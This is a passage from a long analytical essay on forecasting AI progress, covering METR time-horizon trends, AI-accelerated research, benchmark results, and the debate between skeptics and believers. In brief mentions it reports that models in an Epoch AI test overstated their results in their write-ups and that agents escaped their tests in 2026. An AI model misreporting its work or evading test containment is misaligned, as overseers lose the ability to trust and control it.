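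In November, METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days). This is just inside the January range for models since 2023, so the trend seems to have held with the longer tasks.

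### From a trend to a forecast

Turning the trend into a forecast takes one formula:

h(*t*) = h₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here h₀ is today's horizon, *t* is the time that passes and *d* is the doubling time, in the same units as *t*. The central estimate of the horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years and reaches 12 × 64 = 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks of 40 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches little more than three working weeks in the same period.

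| Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| 107 days (low end of METR's range since 2023) | about 1,360 hours |
| 4 months | 768 hours |
| 161 days (high end of that range) | about 278 hours |
| 7 months | about 129 hours |
| No further growth | 12 hours |

An error in the starting horizon matters less than an error in *d*. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, but a factor of 12 is less than four doublings, or about 15 months at the four-month rate. An error within that interval would shift the forecast by at most about that much. The effect of an error in *d* grows with each year of the forecast, because it changes how many doublings fit into that time.

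The formula also assumes that *d* will stay the same, which past data can't guarantee. Suppose horizons will level off at 1,000 hours (an invented ceiling). An S-shaped curve that starts at 12 hours and doubles about every four months at first reaches 46 hours after eight months, while the exponential reaches 48. That difference is too small for METR's tests to detect. After four years, the S-shaped curve has reached 980 hours and the exponential about 49,000. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve. It has seen no slowing, and with data only from the early part of such a curve, small differences lead to wildly different ceilings. That is a fair reason to leave the ceiling out of the chart, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

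The horizon measures task length, so a doubled horizon does not mean that a model is twice as capable. McGuire equated the two in predicting models 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks for AI and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows which of these the step from a week to ten weeks will resemble.

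METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because an experienced employee would already know the project and work faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

How much worse is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. For September 1, Naam projected a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

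Part of this gap may arise because Naam derived his projection from Epoch AI's combined index of tests, not from direct METR measurements. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do, and a few such requests would sharply lower an 80% horizon. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so a low horizon at one company doesn't refute its chart. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend, is more damaging to forecasts. If real work has a longer doubling time than METR's tasks, economic forecasts that use METR's doubling time will be further off each year. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it does, but the doubling time on real work is the right thing to measure.

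### What drives the trend

A trend line shows progress but doesn't explain it. The usual explanation is that companies use more computing power, find better algorithms (ways to get the same result with less computing power), train on more and better data, and increasingly use AI to do the research.

Many forecasters have relied on computing power because outsiders can count chips and data centers. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on December 4, 2026, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high.

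Kaplan can see Anthropic's real numbers, which outsiders have to guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), an earlier outside study, fits his account and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take a thirty-sixth as many in two years. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A company that couldn't buy more chips might keep improving for a while with better algorithms, then find fewer of them because it could run fewer experiments. The fall in technology shares after the November elections is therefore relevant to forecasts, since investors pay for much of the growth in computing.

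Data affects progress unevenly across fields. Companies now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. Some of the recent speed may also be a one-time gain. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can easily multiply that share by ten. Once the share reaches half, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

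The fourth cause is the one that could make AI progress self-reinforcing. In a pilot by METR, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up (METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026)). Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the pilot covers one narrow task whose result can be checked by timing the script.

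The broadest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capability at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

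Forecasters still reacted strongly to the report. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2^0.8 is about 1.7). They had not expected such a large effect so soon. All of them now forecast that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose its human researchers than the AI ones. Before the report, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. But the same calculation gives a useful but modest speed-up of 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range, and 2.4 times at the high end.

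Doubling the speed of research doesn't mean it can double again. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest. A project that took 100 days now takes 46, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even infinitely fast AI would leave 40 days of human work, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5 times. To go faster, AI would have to help with the remaining 40%, and whether it can depends on what that work consists of.

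### Fast gains and stubborn failures

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that the software around a model can affect its score a good deal. But even 70.3% is a very large gain in eight months on a test designed to be hard for AI.

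The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work because it uses freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, measured how often an agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings, and only one more is possible because the score can't exceed 100%. The score therefore has to flatten soon even if the models keep improving at the same pace, so a flattening score on an old test is poor evidence of a slowdown.

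Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and all of them fell short of the standard for employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if they are supposed to check themselves.

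*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested more directly whether a model can come up with a new way to train models. Two models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments to find a method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. This problem will recur because published discoveries soon become training material.

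Other attempts ended the same way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) described agents that did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

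These differences probably arise mostly because AI improves quickly where a computer can check the answer and lags where judgment matters. The Remote Labor Index doesn't quite fit this explanation, since people judge its projects and the scores still rose quickly. AI's judgment may be improving too, but from a lower starting point.

These failures are directly relevant to the 40% of research work in the example above. If AI speeds up the engineering while people supply the ideas, METR's finding at Anthropic and Epoch's finding about invention can both be true. Progress would then stay fast, perhaps faster than in 2024, but would not accelerate without limit. If models learn to supply the ideas as well, the need for human ideas would no longer hold progress back. The models in Epoch's test of invention were at least one version out of date by November, which is one reason not to treat 15%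 as a lasting limit.

### What happened after GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed people who had expected a leap, and some took it as a sign that AI progress was stalling. More careful doubters made narrower claims. One reader of tdo's thread thought GPT-5 would be the biggest release of 2025 and couldn't see how a model with eight times its time horizon would appear that year. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*) had seen reasonable arguments that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by that August. They hadn't, and he concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

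Both were right about 2025. On METR's revised suite, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, has a horizon of 320 minutes, which is about 1.5 times as long and far short of eight times.

A forecast that progress would stall did badly. Opus 4.6 arrived about six months after GPT-5 with a horizon of around 12 hours, more than three times GPT-5's. The low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is only one and a half times GPT-5's, so this measurement alone leaves some doubt, but later results leave much less. GPT-6 Astra's horizon, reported in November 2026 as a work week, is about 11 times GPT-5's if a week means 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks by then. The Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 don't depend on METR's tasks, and most of the gains on both came in 2026.

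People who trusted the trend made mistakes too. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she predicted 24 because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. In contrast, the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had considered possible by August 2025 came about six months late. Trend-based forecasts of what AI will do in a particular year should allow for errors at least this large in either direction.

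### What a slowdown would look like

One disappointing model isn't enough to show that the trend has slowed, as GPT-5 demonstrated. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 implies that the longest time horizon should grow between about 5 and 11 times in a year. If the best models of late 2027 can handle tasks only twice as long as the best models of late 2026 can, the doubling time will have stretched to a year, well outside that range. To test this, METR would need plenty of tasks that take people several weeks, timed on real people. Otherwise the suite will run out of hard tasks, and models will appear to stall even if they are still improving.

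New tests would help check forecasts of rapid AI progress. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to above 70% in eight months. If scores on a successor designed to be just as easy for people stayed near zero for two years while companies worked hard on it, that would be strong evidence against such forecasts.

A slowdown could also show up first in computing efficiency. If Kaplan is right, companies keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing. That yearly gain could fall from sixfold to twofold or threefold, while bigger budgets keep the slowdown from showing in headline scores for a year or so. Outsiders would probably notice late, since Anthropic and its competitors publish little about how much computing each model takes.

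The idea that AI speeds up AI research, which in turn improves AI, needs a separate test. Epoch could repeat its test of invention each year, using a method too new for any model to have read about. Scores that stayed near 15% would suggest that people still limit the pace of research. METR could repeat its assessment of Anthropic, which found the company progressing at twice its earlier rate. If progress fell back to about the earlier rate while AI still did as much of the work, the forecasts of an explosion in 2027 would lose their main support.

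## Is the expectation of rapid progress ideological, or is doubting it?

Nobody can yet run most of the tests that would reveal a slowdown, so people who argue about AI often attack each other's motives instead. Skeptics call the expectation of rapid progress a faith or a sales pitch, and believers say the skeptics are in denial. Each side calls the other's view ideological, meaning people hold it because it suits their interests or identity and would keep holding it whatever happened.

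An ideological view can still be correct. A gold dealer has a financial reason to predict that the price of gold will rise, and sometimes it does. A charge of ideology may therefore be a reason to distrust a person without being evidence about whether AI will keep improving.

### A story older than the technology

In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi blame science fiction for the debate. They trace it to Vernor Vinge, a novelist who wrote in 1993 that machines would soon reach human intelligence and then rapidly surpass it, an event he called the Singularity. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, arrived more than twenty years later. Farrell and Shalizi say many of the people who built and paid for these models already believed in the Singularity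 and planned their businesses around it.

But the idea has a longer and more academic history than that. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann considered runaway machine intelligence in the 1940s and rejected it. Two decades later Jack Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, proposed that self-improving machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Unlike a novelist, Good was making an argument, which people can check for errors.

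The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also make a moral accusation. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarizes their claim that the values behind much of the push for AGI descend from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They add that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI.

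In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that opponents in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delay costs lives, yet both expect the future to become very strange very soon. But people who accept one of the seven ideologies in the acronym often reject others, and Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about facts. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they have a philosophy of the far future.

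The origin of a forecast doesn't show that it is wrong. Several pioneers of rocketry took up the subject after reading Jules Verne, and their rockets worked. But agreement among a hundred people is weaker evidence if they all learned to expect the Singularity from the same books and forums, because they did not reach that conclusion independently.

Gebru and Torres also argue in their abstract that nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. A prediction of AGI that doesn't define the term can't be tested either, because no result could count against it. A prediction that agents will complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2028 can be tested, and it doesn't rely on Vinge or longtermism.

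### Who profits

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets." The writer Dan Kagan-Kans quotes and attacks the line in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay in Transformer. Companies that spend far more than they earn have to persuade investors about the future, and a disappointing product doesn't disprove a promise about the next one. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes consumer chatbots as brilliant marketing for the idea that big advances are coming soon. It also cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a threshold that a company could approach by raising its prices as well as by improving its AI.

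All this is a reason to discount what executives say and give more weight to people with less to gain. METR and Epoch AI sell no models, and Coxon gave up his equity. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio considers the evidence for AGI flimsy and compares a conference about it to a service in someone else's church, but in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) he rejects the idea that the people he meets there are cynics and frauds.

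The word "con" also implies that the product is worth little, and customers evidently disagree. Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* gives Anthropic's annualized revenue as $1 billion in January 2025 and $45 billion in May 2026. Businesses do waste money on fashions, as many did on blockchain, but growth that fast is hard to explain if the product doesn't work. The revenue is good evidence that the models now on sale are useful, though only weak evidence of what models will be able to do in 2030.

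### What the forecasts crowd out

The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of superintelligence suits AI companies because it concerns risks that don't threaten their current business. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A discriminatory algorithm, however, could get them fined next year. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also object to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs every violation of human rights today.

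Farrell and Shalizi had made a similar complaint a year before their 2026 essay, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) called the story of superintelligent agents a distraction from the problems that existing models pose. They preferred to compare AI to print, markets and bureaucracies, which also summarize what huge numbers of people know and which changed society profoundly without having minds.

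There is little evidence on whether one concern displaces the other. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research, but that figure doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. In Congress, the two kinds of concern have mostly risen together, and Senator Sanders discusses both electricity bills and extinction in the same op-ed. Even if one concern does distract from the other, that isn't evidence about how fast AI will improve.

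Two related objections do concern whether the forecast is true. Salvaggio thinks many apparent improvements are tricks of interface design, or more fluent sentences that readers mistake for thought. If he were right, much of the trend would be an illusion. But his explanation can't account for METR's results, because a program checks whether each task is done, and fluent writing doesn't raise the score.

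Loi and colleagues accuse forecasters of technological determinism, meaning that they treat AGI as a fixed fact when it is an outcome that governments could promote or prevent. A forecast that ignores possible laws will indeed be wrong if strict enough laws pass. But the example they quote is less deterministic than they suggest. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that for business to go on as usual, current trends "must effectively grind to a halt," which allows for the possibility that someone halts them.

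### How belief pays for itself

Belief in rapid progress can help bring it about. Investors who expect better models pay for data centers, researchers use them to run more experiments, and the better models that result attract more investors. By Bregman's figures, four companies' 2026 budgets for AI infrastructure total three times the cost of the Marshall Plan, which paid for rebuilding Western Europe after 1945.

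This loop makes the forecast more likely to come true, though critics sometimes mention it as if it discredited the forecast. Chipmakers spent decades planning around Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, and their planning helped keep it accurate. But the loop also makes the forecast fragile, because money can't buy a discovery that nobody knows how to make, and investors can lose confidence, as some did in November.

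Beliefs about AI also affect decisions that have nothing to do with building it. In *AI as Social Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi describe a conversation one of them had shortly after the 2024 election with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government. Asked whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security, the person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026, so the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. One anonymous remark can't explain the cuts, which Farrell and Shalizi say had many causes, but it is a clear case of someone treating rapid progress as certain and accepting a large loss of expertise as a result.

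### Parrots, an octopus and the limits of text

Some skeptics have an argument about the machines themselves. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

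M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. M contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*, and understanding means working out *i* from *e*. A language model, as they define it, learns only to predict strings of text. That text contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that the model cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

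They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help, and the bear eats A before A notices the deception.

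In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two colleagues expressed the argument in a now-famous phrase, calling language models "stochastic parrots" that produce likely sequences of words without understanding what the words refer to. Transformer reports that their paper has been cited around 8,000 times.

The argument covers only systems that learn from text alone, so it isn't a forecast of what AI in general will be able to do. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code paired with tests that specify the right output. Developers now train the leading models on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on programs that the models write, run and correct. The conclusion could therefore be true of models trained only on text but irrelevant to the best models of 2026.

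A system can also do a job without understanding it in this sense, and Bender and Koller came close to conceding this. In 2020, some researchers were building translation systems from separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if those systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. The same argument can be made about chemistry, hacking or any other task. An AI agent that locks a hospital's records does the same harm whether or not it has communicative intent.

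"Climbing towards NLU," a 2020 paper, made one prediction that others could check, and it soon failed. Given the words "Three plus five equals," OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 answered wrongly in four of five attempts and gave no answer in the other. The paper argued that such a problem was beyond "any pure LM," meaning a language model trained only on text. That same year, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text and almost always added two-digit numbers correctly after seeing a few examples. A defender could reply that the internet is full of worked sums, which give a model information about meaning by pairing questions with answers, much as tests do for code. But if ordinary web pages contain that much information about meaning, hardly any real system learns from form alone.

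Many skeptics don't rely on this argument. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day learn about the world as people do. They claim that making large models bigger won't turn them into agents that revise their picture of the world and set new goals. This is closer to a forecast. The agents that escaped their tests in 2026 are some evidence against it, although by then developers had done much more than make the models bigger.

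### The counter-charge

Kagan-Kans thinks the parrot argument has allowed much of the American left to ignore AI. In Transformer, he quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 describing chatbots as machines that merely predict words or match patterns. He argues that readers mistake this position in the philosophy of language for a finding about what AI can do. He compares the description to the remark that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which makes the gas sound unimportant even though it absorbs infrared radiation in ways that nitrogen and oxygen can't.

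He also offers a reason the two sides hear such different things about AI. The researchers most optimistic about AI tended to leave universities for companies, which had the computing power they needed. Those who stayed were more doubtful on average, and peer review is so slow that their papers often describe models a generation or two old. He thinks this has probably made industry too optimistic and academia too skeptical.

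Kagan-Kans is less convincing when he finds it absurd that left-wing critics expect bosses to replace workers with AI that can't do the work. Bosses sometimes do this. Bregman mentions the payments company Klarna, which replaced 700 customer service workers with AI and then quietly rehired people because customers couldn't stand the bot. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, Hayes opens an interview with the technology writer Brian Merchant by asking what happens when a technology can remake the world without working very well.

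Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian who counts himself a progressive, calls the skeptics deniers. Climate deniers first said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people hadn't caused it, then that it wouldn't be so bad. Bregman sees AI skeptics retreating in the same way, first calling AI a parrot, then saying that it would never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then calling the industry a bubble. He finds METR's chart scarier than the chart of carbon dioxide in the 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, where Al Gore stood on a scissor lift to reach the future end of the line.

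Skeptics have moved the goalposts only if the same people held both the earlier and the later positions. Bregman names Noam Chomsky, Bender and Gebru as early skeptics but attributes the later positions to nobody, so his list may describe several groups that each held one opinion. He also says the early skeptics' central conviction was that AI would hit a wall "any minute now," which confuses the argument that machines can't understand language with a prediction that they will stop improving. The magazines made the same mistake in the opposite direction.

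### How far the climate comparison holds

Climate science had a physical theory long before it had a clear trend. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat around 1860, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm or cool if the amount of the gas changed. A standard modern approximation is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

where C₀ and C are the concentrations of carbon dioxide before and after, and ΔF is the extra heating in watts per square meter. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts. Physicists can work out the 5.35 from how the gas absorbs radiation, without looking at the temperature record at all. The resulting warming is less certain because clouds and ice respond too, but in 2021 the UN's climate panel put the likely range for a doubling at 2.5 to 4°C. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom.

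AI forecasters have nothing as good. They can estimate the doubling time of METR's trend only from the trend itself, so the estimate depends on which years they include. Bregman gives it as three months, but the figures he lists, from 30 seconds in 2022 to 6 hours in 2025, imply nearly four. Doubling times of four months and seven months lead to two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of six. The nearest thing to a theory is a set of scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's errors in predicting text to the computing power and data used to train it. They describe those errors well, but nobody can derive from them when a model will be able to run a company's accounts.

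Someone who doubted global warming in 2006 therefore had to explain away well-tested physics. Doubting an AI forecast in 2026 only requires doubting that a trend will continue, so it's unfair to call it denial. The comparison with climate denial fits claims about the present much better. A writer who insists that AI can't produce working code is rejecting measurements, as is a senator who insists that the planet hasn't warmed.

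Kagan-Kans's carbon dioxide analogy has a similar limit. It shows that a mechanism can sound trivial and still have large effects, but not that predicting words has them. For that, he needs an equivalent of infrared absorption. He suggests that predicting text across millions of different cases probably forces a model to build representations of the world. This is plausible, but it doesn't quantify the effect, as the figure of 3.7 watts per square meter does for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

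In one respect, AI skeptics have less excuse than climate skeptics did, because claims about AI are often tested within a year. The climate responds over decades, so people could be wrong about it for most of a career without having to face the fact.

### Winning the public without settling the facts

Brian Merchant's reply to Kagan-Kans, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, is mostly about politics. He points to polls that show more concern than enthusiasm, to coalitions that have stopped data centers, and to the 2023 strikes, in which actors and screenwriters won wide sympathy for demanding limits on AI. He traces much of this to left-liberal criticism of what AI does to jobs, energy use and artists' rights. He also suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

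Opposition to data centers did keep growing. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. The left's share of the credit is harder to judge. Merchant gives some of it to AI executives, who keep saying they intend to automate the world's jobs. In September Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, described an argument that owes very little to the left, a speaker's warning to a hard-right audience that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants."

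Popularity also doesn't settle Kagan-Kans's main complaint, that the left doesn't understand the technology. Merchant doesn't defend the view that AI is useless. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he said there was little controversy over whether it can write code. His description of Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter gives readers a reason to discount the complaint because of its source, but people on the left have made it too. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk* introduces an article in a socialist magazine whose author wrote that the left, by and large, "isn't seriously engaging with AI."

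Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, which heads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans about her own side. She attributes much of the left's success with the public to the AI industry's bad behavior, and thinks a movement that dismisses the technology can't offer a convincing account of how people should live with it. The most compelling argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon. She wants progressives to talk about families, meaning and human dignity as well as corporate power.

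Bracy doesn't take a side on the forecast. She writes that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter. At least not politically," because AI is already reshaping society. She is right about laws that protect workers and consumers from present systems, but the likelihood of rapid progress matters a great deal for a ban on superintelligence or a halt of several years, because those measures would do more harm than good if AI is about to level off.

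### One test for both sides

A fair way to look for ideology is to ask everyone whether they named in advance something that would count against their view, and whether they changed their minds when it happened.

| Who | What they said | What happened | Did they change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Simple sums are beyond any pure language model | GPT-3 could do them the same year | Bender has changed little |
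| Sam Altman | AGI was possible in 2025 | Nobody had agreed on what would count | The result can't show |
| Dean Ball | He would reconsider his view of safety laws if models learned to catch their own mistakes | OpenAI's o1 did | Yes, he backed SB 53 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | There were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 | It came about six months late | Yes, he concluded that 2025 had brought no very large jumps |
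| Jack Clark | There is a 60% chance that AI will build better AI by itself by 2028 | It isn't due yet | Too early to tell |

Bender and Koller did better on the first question than most critics because they published specific tasks and named a translation result that would seem to contradict them. They did worse on the second, since they had an alternative explanation ready before the result came in, and Kagan-Kans reports that Bender has shown little sign of changing her view as models have improved. Bender (2026) is right to object that "artificial intelligence" still has no precise definition, but that objection is about vocabulary, and no test score could answer it.

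The magazine n+1 made a more testable prediction in the fall of 2025, when it wrote that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall." The prediction was wrong. As Kagan-Kans points out in Transformer, three much stronger models came out within weeks.

Farrell and Shalizi say in their 2026 essay that they aren't trying to predict the future, but they do predict that neither today's best models nor their near-future successors will make bureaucratic trade-offs more reliably than groups of people do. This would be hard to disprove, because they regard a choice between, say, war production and civilian needs as political, with no correct answer for a machine to find. If they are right, this limit would remain however much AI improved, so it isn't evidence about how much progress there will be.

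Of the claims that AI will progress rapidly, Altman's is the least useful. In January 2025 he said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Loi and colleagues report that he thought it achievable that year. Without a fixed definition of AGI, he could announce success or postpone it without contradicting himself. Clark's forecast, which Bregman reports, has a date and a probability, but a single outcome won't settle whether he was right, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time.

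Ball and Greenblatt passed, which was easier because both had something specific to check. Believers generally look better on this test than skeptics because many of them publish numbers and revise them in public. But since late 2025 nearly all the surprises have supported their view. Forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra and Eli Lifland have revised toward faster progress, and accepting evidence that one was more right than one thought takes little open-mindedness. The disappointment after GPT-5 lasted only a few months. Skeptics have repeatedly had to respond to unwelcome evidence, while most believers haven't yet faced a year of it.

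## Can one take AI seriously and expect slow change?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known counterexample to the claim that everyone who takes AI seriously expects rapid gains. They describe themselves as enthusiastic early adopters of AI and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones, but they expect the change to take decades. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. By "normal" they don't mean minor or predictable.

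Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that society will change quickly, which is different from doubting that AI will improve quickly. Their essay accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly." They found it strange that GPT-5's poor reception had won them readers, since by their reasoning a disappointing model doesn't support their thesis any more than a breakthrough undermines it. So a legislator could share their view, know exactly what AI can do today and still think there is a substantial chance that capabilities will grow fast.

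### From a new method to a changed economy

Their argument depends on a chain of four stages, which Narayanan (2026) illustrated with programming in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* First, researchers develop methods, such as large language models, whose capabilities improve quickly. Companies then build products on them, such as coding agents. Early adopters learn how to use the products by trial and error. Finally, organizations and whole industries adapt. Narayanan speculated that cheap software might lead every team to build its own, which might leave software companies with little to sell.

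He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in programming. His favorite precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else in place, which didn't work well. The benefits came after they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and required new training, hiring practices and labor laws.

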